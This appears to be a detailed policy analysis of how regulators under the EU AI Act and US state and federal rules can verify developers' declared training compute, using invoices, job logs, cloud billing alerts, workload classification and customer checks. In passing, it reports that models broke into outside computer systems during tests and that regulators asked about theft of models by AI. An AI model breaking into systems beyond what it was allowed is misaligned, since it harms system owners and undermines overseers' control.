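The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from maintaining this documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that releases a free and open-source model and puts its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore claim the exemption based on the figure that the regulator wants to check.

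### When the invoices don't match the declaration

Suppose a developer, in answer to a request, declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model. The regulator also has invoices showing that the developer rented 16,000 Nvidia H100s for 60 days, or 23 million chip-hours. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed:

16,000 × (60 × 86,400 s) × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

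That is more than three times both the threshold and the declared total. At the same utilisation, the declared run would have taken 6.3 million chip-hours, or about 16 days on all 16,000 chips. The other 44 days, nearly 17 million chip-hours, need an explanation.

The developer might reply that the model has 150 billion parameters and processed 10 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula gives exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This supports the figure for pre-training, but the formula leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data and the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The developer could have spent many of the remaining hours on either.

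There are also innocent explanations, and most of them leave some record:

| Explanation | Does the compute count towards the EU total? | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | No, if staff only learned lessons from them | The log of every job on the cluster, with its purpose, dates and chips |
| Serving users | No | Request logs, matched with customers' bills |
| Failed runs | No, if the developer discarded the results; yes, if the final model started from their weights | Restart logs and the chain of checkpoints |
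| Training a different model | Not for this model | The other model's own documentation and checkpoints |
| Testing the model, or training a reward model | No | Job logs and the test results |
| Idle or broken chips | No | Power readings, the cloud provider's fault reports |
| Low utilisation | The operations count, but there were fewer of them | Logs of tokens processed per second |

Low utilisation could not plausibly explain the whole gap, because utilisation would have to have been 11%. Power readings would help a regulator check whether chips sat idle. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts when running, including its share of the server and cooling, 60 days of full use would take around 32,000 megawatt-hours, while the declared run would take about 9,000. A meter reading near the higher figure would show that the chips were busy for most of the period.

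A record of how busy the chips were would not show what they were doing. Serving users and generating synthetic data are especially hard to tell apart, because in both cases the chips run a finished model to produce text. Customers' bills can help distinguish the two, since nobody outside the company pays for text that the developer generates for its own training.

The regulator also needs the explanations to be nearly complete. The declared total is 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could make up that difference in about 700,000 chip-hours, or less than two days. Even if the developer accounted for 95% of the unexplained hours, the remaining 5% could still put the model over the threshold. Invoices alone therefore give the regulator good grounds to ask questions, but they don't prove that the developer broke the law.

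### Is the total enough?

A regulator with a small staff might prefer to collect only the total training compute and ask for more information when something looks wrong.

A developer's legal duty depends only on its total training compute, but that total depends on how the developer classified its work. The regulator therefore needs at least a breakdown of what the developer included and left out.

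The developer usually knows the total training compute better than anyone else, but Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may not always be reliable, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

The threat of a fine may not keep developers honest if they are unlikely to be caught. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. But if its chance of getting caught is one in twenty, the expected fine is at most €15 million, and the company may decide that complying would cost more. A regulator with only a total compute figure would depend heavily on tips from insiders. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler reports, but the office cannot count on anyone using it.

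Moderate errors in reported training compute matter for models close to the threshold, where the developer also has the most to gain from a small understatement. Most models are far enough from the threshold that such errors do not matter.

The weakest premise is that the regulator can always ask for more information if it becomes suspicious. A regulator that collects only totals will seldom have a reason to ask. In the example, the figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP looked ordinary until the regulator saw the invoices.

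A developer that accepts it is above the threshold need only report its total. If a developer reports a total below the threshold but had enough chips to exceed it, the regulator should also collect accounts that it can reconcile, whether or not it suspects misreporting. It could then request run records only when the accounts leave a case unresolved.

### Trade secrets and theft

Developers have good reasons not to want to hand over more. Training figures reveal parts of a company's method, and rivals can combine them. Anyone who knows that a dense model has 400 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train can work out that it processed about 10 trillion tokens. A competitor who knew the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning would learn where the developer sees the best returns. Checkpoints are even more sensitive, because anyone who steals a late one has more or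 less the finished model.

EU law treats this mainly as a question of confidentiality. Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities must protect the trade secrets they receive and have adequate cybersecurity. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies too much. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, and a company can often obstruct access just by claiming that something is confidential.

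Regulators can protect a company's trade secrets and still supervise it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about automated credit scoring. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the other side may see. If the same rule applied to training compute, a developer could keep its token count from the public and competitors, but not from the AI Office.

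Competitors could also try to see the information if the Commission's files became part of a case. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under draft rules from October 2026, model developers would get access to the file only through outside advisers.

None of this prevents hacking. A regulator that collected checkpoints from every leading developer would hold several of the world's most valuable models in one place, and it would probably have a smaller security budget than any of their owners. Even the accounts would be worth stealing, since together they would show where the largest clusters are and how each company trains its models.

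The best protection is for the regulator not to hold the most sensitive material. Its staff could examine checkpoints on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. The developer could also give the regulator a hash of each checkpoint and log as training proceeds. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and altering the file changes it. The regulator could later use the hashes to check that the records had not been altered, but not that they were true in the first place. The Model Documentation Form already includes a secure hash as one way to identify a model, but has no equivalent for training records.

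In the longer term, chips might produce trustworthy reports of the computation they performed without revealing code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as promising but lists tampering and leaks of private information among the unsolved problems.

Secrecy and security are strong reasons not to send checkpoints to a regulator, but much weaker reasons not to send invoices and records of chip-hours, which a cloud provider already has and which reveal little about how a model works.

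### How long to keep the records

Under the Code of Practice, signatories keep earlier versions of the model documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. If a developer released a model in 2026 and replaced a version of its documentation in 2034, it would have to keep the old version for only two more years.

The ten-year rule covers the documentation but not all the evidence behind it. Signatories promise to keep the documented information as proof of compliance and protect it from unintended changes, but the Code's transparency chapter sets no retention period for job logs, power readings or checkpoints. In 2035, a developer could still have its declared compute total but no records to check it against.

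The time limit for imposing fines is a guide to how long developers should keep those records. According to Rijo, the October draft sets this limit at five years, and any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. If a developer deleted its job logs after two years, the Commission could still have several years to bring a case but little evidence to support it.

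Keeping job logs, invoices and hashes for ten years would cost little. Checkpoints are larger. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes and a hundred copies 80 terabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. A company that spent tens of millions of dollars on a run could afford the storage, but it would have to guard every copy against theft. A regulator could reasonably let developers delete most checkpoints after a year or two, provided they kept the logs and nobody had disputed the total.

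## Legal powers to obtain the information

A regulator can use cloud invoices and job logs only if it can make a company hand them over. The European Commission has been able to demand them from developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. California's and New York's AI laws include no such power, although both states' attorneys general have general powers to demand documents.

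In the EU, developers' duties began a year before the Commission's enforcement powers. During that year, the AI Office relied on informal exchanges with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues are still its "first tool of choice", and it keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

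### Notification and requests for information

A case should start when the developer notifies the Commission that its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the developer does not do so, Article 52 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model. The Commission may learn of it from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold.

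The Commission can then use Article 91 to request the developer's technical documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The power to request additional information matters more for compute, because it can cover details that the Model Documentation Form leaves out. Notification is one of the duties in the Act, so the Commission can request job logs and invoices even from a developer that says it had nothing to notify because its model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

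Article 91 covers only the provider of the model concerned. The Commission can ask a developer for its copies of the cloud bills, but it cannot use this article to ask the cloud company for the originals. A company might also deny that it is a provider, for example by arguing that its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission would have to show that the company is a provider before it could require an answer.

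The developer also decides which files to provide in response to the request. Officials cannot use Article 91 to search its systems or question its engineers, so they rely on the threat of a fine to deter it from leaving anything out.

### Evaluating the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk category. If a developer denies having crossed the threshold, the office therefore has to request information and show that the reply was inadequate before evaluating the model.

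The European Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which it adopted on 20 July 2026 and which came into force on 10 August. Evaluators can ask for access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) and for access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. Their access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't delay the tests. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

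These extensive powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how much compute went into it. Evaluators can determine the number of parameters from the weights, but that is only one of the two figures in the 6 × P × D formula. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and evaluators find that the dense model has 200 billion parameters. With the same number of tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the developer had instead understated the number of tokens, evaluators could not detect this from the weights.

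It is debatable whether evaluators could also demand training logs and old checkpoints. Employees have access to them, which supports the Commission's case for demanding them. But Article 92 concerns access to the model, and the regulation refers to the infrastructure "used for hosting" it, which may not be the cluster that trained it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it requested the logs under Article 91.

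The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI developer, or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security, and the developer can object if it thinks an expert is not independent. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

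### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. Article 93 does not list Article 52, which contains the duty to notify, so the Commission could not easily use it to order a late notification. The Commission could itself designate the model instead. Article 93 does not rule out recalling a model because its developer hid the training compute, but the measure has to be "necessary and appropriate", and a recall would be hard to justify if the model was otherwise safe.

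Under Article 101, the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds are:

- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

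In compute cases, a false answer may be the most useful ground for a fine, because the Commission has to prove only that a particular statement was wrong. To fine a developer for failing to notify, it has to win the arguments about what counts towards the total. If a developer says it rented 6 million chip-hours and its invoices show 23 million, the Commission can prove the answer false without settling what counts as training compute. It would therefore help to ask for chip-hours, dates and token counts as well as a total, since a wrong total is easier to defend as a reasonable estimate than a figure that the developer's invoices contradict.

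The requirement of intent or negligence protects a developer that made an honest estimate within the 30% margin, but gives less protection to one that never made an estimate.

Article 101 is weaker against delay. It empowers the Commission only to impose fines, although its rules for setting the amount of a penalty also mention periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies. The Commission could still fine a developer for not answering, but it has no clear way to charge more for each further week of delay.

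Before it fines a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence, where a developer would put its logs. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. Normally, only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file on its behalf. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

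The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A missing notification would probably not be enough without some evidence that the model was dangerous.

The five-year limit on imposing fines, with a ten-year maximum, is already in force for general-purpose models. The October draft that Rijo described is probably the parallel rules for AI systems. Under the European Commission's July regulation, the five-year period restarts when the Commission requests information or access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. Time in court does not count. For a continuing infringement, the period begins only when the infringement ends. The Commission could argue that a failure to notify continues until the developer notifies. If so,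 a developer could not wait out the deadline by staying silent.

### Whether officials can enter a developer's premises

The EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744 or the "AI Omnibus", gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections. This power applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models. An AI system here means a product built on a model, as ChatGPT is built on OpenAI's models.

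In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the inspection power is in a new Article 75a, and the office can use it for its tasks under Article 75(1). Those tasks concern AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The powers over models are in a separate part of the Act, Articles 88 to 94. The Omnibus did not amend those articles or Article 101. Mondaq also distinguishes between systems and models, and mentions inspections only in connection with AI systems.

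For those systems, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, they can ask the police for help. The office can also order a company to preserve data, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent powers.

The distinction may be less sharp in practice, because the leading developers sell AI systems built on their own models. Officials who lawfully inspected such a company over its chatbot might come across records of the training run. Article 75a limits the use of what they collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. The Commission could therefore argue that it may use the training records in a case about the compute threshold.

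The office could not safely plan an inspection for that purpose. It has to tell the company what the inspection is about, and officials may examine only material relevant to their tasks. A recital adds that the office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a related specified power. A company that thought the chatbot investigation was a pretext could challenge it in the Court of Justice and would have a reasonable case. The power also covers only premises in the EU.

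### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in dealings with the office, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because two news outlets reported the requests on 26 August. In one of those reports, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), she also posted about enforcement on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain Mondaq's date.

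*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the other report of 26 August, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for the copyright requests alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, which suggests that 30 was roughly the total for both groups. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not published a list.

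The safety questions followed several incidents in which models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

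None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, although the Commission has not published the requests. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating models and reducing risks. The office must therefore have decided beforehand which developers were in that group, presumably using their notifications and what it learned in the dialogues. If so, it would have sent the shorter set of questions to a developer that had wrongly placed its model below 10^25 FLOP.

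The office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple request", although it can be fined for answering with incorrect or misleading information. Article 91 makes no such distinction, so a model developer has to reply whatever the letter's title. The Commission may be more patient than the law requires. Euractiv reports that if a company didn't answer, the Commission could send a second request and fine the company if it ignored that one too.

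### Staff and whistleblowers

Regulators also need enough staff to review the information they obtain with these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, citing a reply Virkkunen gave before the powers took effect. That is only slightly more than the 33 models Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and checking compute is a small part of the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

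The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. It also gives the office more AI systems to supervise, so extra staff would not necessarily give the office more time for models.

A small office cannot audit every developer, so it will need a way to choose which ones to examine. Insider tips are one of the few ways it could learn of a false declaration that looks plausible from outside. For example, an engineer who worked on a training run may know that the declared total leaves out half the reinforcement learning. The office's Whistleblower Tool is open to people who work with developers of AI systems or general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation,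 to people who report infringements of the Act.

Other outsiders have fewer options. The office's general Complaint Tool covers AI systems, not models. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it covers only infringements of Articles 53 to 55, and a missing notification falls under Article 52. A customer who suspected a missing notification could still write to the office, but would not have the formal right of complaint that the Act provides for other breaches.

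### California and New York

The two American state laws give regulators much less to work with:

| | EU | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; the Department of Financial Services houses the oversight office |
| Main filings with the authorities | Notification; documentation on request | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments | Registration; incident reports |
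| Must the developer file its training compute? | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to demand compute records | Article 91, from the developer | General subpoena power | General subpoena power |

In California, developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They publish their safety frameworks and a report on each model when they release it. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours once its law takes effect.

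A developer that concludes its model is below 10^26 operations has none of these duties for that model, and neither state requires it to submit the calculation. The authorities therefore have no official statement from the developer that they could check or that could later prove false. A developer just below the EU threshold does not notify anyone either, but it usually has to document its training compute.

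The attorneys general do have other powers. California's Government Code allows the state's Attorney General to subpoena documents when investigating a suspected violation of state law, and New York's Executive Law gives its Attorney General a similar power when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. Neither power is specific to AI or to developers, so a state investigator could also subpoena records from a cloud company, which the Commission cannot do under Article 91. But an attorney general would need some reason to open an investigation, and a developer that has filed nothing gives little cause for suspicion.

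California's penalties also give developers less reason to be careful than the EU's. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is about 300 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Prosecutors could allege several violations, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a developer close to the threshold could reasonably regard a $1 million fine as a minor expense.

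SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law to the Attorney General, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The engineers who schedule training runs and know how many chip-hours they use may not be in that group. But California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and New York has a similar statute.

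### Federal reporting under Executive Order 14110

For a little over a year, the US federal government could demand more information about compute than either state can now. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Companies that were training, or planned to train, a model above 10^26 operations had to report their training activities, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful each was, so the government could in principle have compared a developer's training plans with its clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly and to give companies 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. It had not finalised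 the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

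## Evidence from cloud providers and chip sellers

A regulator can test a developer's declaration only against records that the developer did not write. Chip-hours, job logs and token counts from one company may agree because the same people prepared them. A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps records so that it can bill its customers. The customer will object if the bill includes too many chip-hours, and the provider loses money if it includes too few, so two companies with opposing interests have accepted the figure on the invoice.

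### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows what type of chips a customer has rented, how many, for how long and how they are networked. It also measures power use and data traffic to keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often already used such data to understand what customers were running.

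A customer cannot easily falsify the number of chip-hours in a provider's records, because the provider counts them, but it can give a false name or address. It could also disguise its power use and traffic, which depend on its software, though this would probably slow training.

A cloud provider normally cannot read the customer's code, training data or model, so it does not know what the work is for, but network data gives some clues. Training a large model needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them and little internet traffic, while serving users involves a constant flow of outside requests. Providers already meter outside traffic, and this could help them distinguish serving users from generating private training data, which does not need such traffic.

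### An alert based on bills

A provider could warn a regulator about a large customer using nothing but its billing system. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, one H100 performs this much computation in an hour:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 s ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP

Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million H100-hours, and 10^26 takes about 70 million. Even at full speed, 10^25 FLOP would take 2.8 million H100-hours of 16-bit training, or about half that with 8-bit numbers. A provider could treat 2.8 million as a first warning and 7 million as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation:

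| H100s rented | Days to 2.8 million chip-hours | Days to 7 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117 | 292 |
| 4,000 | 29 | 73 |
| 16,000 | 7 | 18 |
| 64,000 | 2 | 5 |

Ansari describes a similar proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers would issue warnings when a customer's chip-hours reached set fractions of a legal threshold.

The provider would have to choose its alert level and counting period carefully. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak speed used here, about 38,000 would be enough, so a provider that waited for a customer to rent 60,000 would miss some runs above the American thresholds. Restarting the count every quarter would also be a mistake. A customer with 3,000 H100s would use about 6.6 million chip-hours per quarter and never trigger the 7 million alert,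 although its total for the year would be enough for 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

An alert shows only that a customer could have crossed the threshold, since the customer may have trained ten small models or none at all. Alerts would add almost nothing for the largest developers, because a fleet the size of OpenAI's in 2025, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, uses 7 million chip-hours in about four hours. They would be most useful for medium-sized customers that have not notified anyone and may be unknown to the regulator.

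### Telling training from other work

After an alert, the provider would want to know how many of the chip-hours went into training. One way to estimate this is workload classification, in which a program learns from examples how power use, memory use or network traffic differs between kinds of work and uses those differences to label new jobs.

Supporters often cite an accuracy of 95%. Heim and colleagues describe this as the accuracy of distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and Ansari describes it as the accuracy of identifying AI training, but the original experiment measured neither.

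*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released sensor readings from 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The jobs ran ten families of neural network, in 26 versions, and the challenge was to identify which network was running. The paper's best attempt was right 93% of the time. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised this to just over 95%.

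All 3,430 jobs were deep learning, and Tang and colleagues describe them as training jobs. Since the data included no other kind of job, the 95% figure doesn't show that a program can tell training from other work. The readings covered each chip's activity, memory, temperature and power, but not network traffic. The chips were V100s, two generations older than the H100. Weiss and colleagues also seem to have split the data by chip recording rather than by job. If so, recordings from the same job could have been in both the data the program learned from and the data used to test it.

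*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and other work on nine types of Nvidia chip. Its program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using readings that the chips already provide once a second. When users tried to disguise their training, the program still caught most attempts, although its detection rate fell to 43% in the hardest case. None of the machines had more than eight chips, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands.

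Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. In ordinary use, the program mislabelled about 3% of readings from other work as training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 50 of which are training models, and judges each from one short recording. It would correctly flag 49 or 50 and wrongly flag about 29, so more than a third of its reports would be wrong. Repeated readings would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by work that always resembles training. Heim and colleagues warn that an error rate of 5% may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

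Even a perfectly accurate program could give the wrong total. It might well label a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as inference, although they probably count towards the EU threshold. A provider that subtracted all "inference" hours from a customer's billed hours could therefore leave out most of the compute the customer used for reinforcement learning.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved questions whether providers can reliably tell from their data if a training job exceeds a threshold. The newer experiments do not answer this question, because recognising training on a few chips is only part of calculating a model's total training compute. For now, a provider could reasonably use classification to decide which customers to question, but a regulator should not treat the result as proof.

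### Know-your-customer rules

Billing records are of little use if the regulator cannot tell who the customer is. Know-your-customer rules, which banks have long followed to prevent money laundering, require a company to verify who its customers are and who ultimately owns them. Without such checks, a developer could rent chips through several shell companies and keep each account below the alert level.

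In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed rules of this kind for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Providers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity and report any foreign customer's deal to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty to report would have applied if a provider knew of such training or was aware of a high probability of it, and that deliberately avoiding the facts would have been no excuse. A provider that had billed a customer for 70 million H100-hours would have found it hard to claim that it did not know about the training.

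The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have helped regulators check a US developer using a US cloud. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers that use enough compute to train the most advanced models. Commerce does not appear to have finalised even its original proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the duty to report training.

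The United States introduced a different set of customer checks through an export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

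This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore covers some customers that are too small to cross the EU threshold quickly.

The rule gives data centres a strong reason to collect information about their customers. Katten notes that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and operators may need to find out about their customers' customers. These checks concern ownership and capacity, and a provider can pass them without calculating how much compute went into any model.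 But the records would be a useful starting point for an AI regulator with the power to obtain them. Article 91 does not give the European Commission that power.

### Provisioning audits

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits that would calculate each customer's compute. The audits are meant to enforce possible limits on how much computing power foreign cloud companies could sell, but the same procedure would suit a training compute threshold.

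The provider would collect its billing records and the logs showing which chips it had assigned to each customer. It would then apply the hardware formula to every job. If it had not measured utilisation, it could assume a standard value or estimate it from power use. It would add up each customer's jobs, compare the result with the chip-hours it had billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers above a set number of chip-hours per quarter, and rate the audits' effectiveness as medium.

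Comparing the jobs with the bills would reveal missing jobs, but not computing capacity that the provider gave away or used itself, so an auditor should also compare the jobs with the total chip-hours available. Suppose a provider has 50,000 H100s, which gives it about 219 million chip-hours in half a year. If its customer reports add up to 180 million, the provider should explain the other 39 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but at 40% utilisation those hours would be enough to train five models above the EU threshold.

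Two reports a year would also be too slow to prompt an early notification. A customer with 16,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days, months before the next report. Billing alerts would give earlier warning, and auditors could check afterwards that the provider had issued the alerts.

### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud records are least useful for some of the companies regulators most need to check. Google trains models in its own data centres, so no outside provider has billing records for that training. When a developer does use an outside provider, the provider may not be independent, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues point out that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress in AI.

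Other companies have records of a developer's own data centres, though none of them has a full equivalent of a cloud bill:

| Source | What its records can show | What they do not show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker or seller | Type and number of chips delivered, with dates | Later resale, chips from other sellers, what the chips did |
| Landlord | Who rents the site, since when, and how much power it can use | How many chips are inside |
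| Electricity supplier | How much power the site used, often hour by hour | What kind of work the chips did |
| Financial auditor | Spending on chips, electricity and rented computing | Compute used for a particular model |

Sales records can show that a small developer stayed below a compute threshold. Running at full 16-bit speed for a year, 300 H100s would perform only 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that had bought no more than 300 and rented nothing could not have crossed the EU threshold within the year, unless it trained in 8-bit. But 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If their owner declared that it had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, the sales records would neither support nor contradict that figure.

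The records may also be incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a large network of small resellers, so no single seller necessarily knows how many chips a developer owns. US export filings list the quantities and buyers of past shipments, but not what is in a building today. A US scheme for approved foreign data centres required inventory logs and half-yearly reports, but the November rule abolished it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Google also designs its own AI chips, so the nearest equivalent of an outside seller is the factories that make them.

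Sellers can be dishonest too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. A regulator would be safer checking a seller's figures against the buyer's accounts and electricity use.

Electricity records are better for measuring a site than for identifying a training run. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 7 million H100-hours use around 9,800 megawatt-hours. A site drawing 1.1 gigawatts, like the one at New Carlisle, uses that much in nine hours, so a regulator could not tell from its meter whether a particular run crossed the threshold. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. Since 500 kilowatts can power only a few hundred H100s, the requirement should cover most sites that could reach 10^25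 FLOP within a year.

Financial auditors may be able to provide some evidence of what a developer used its computing for. A company's accounts normally separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, so the company has to divide its computing bill between the two. If a developer told investors that 60% of its computing costs were for research but told a regulator that nearly all its chips were serving users, it would have to explain the difference. But the accounts would cover a whole year and many models, and the division would depend on the company's own method.

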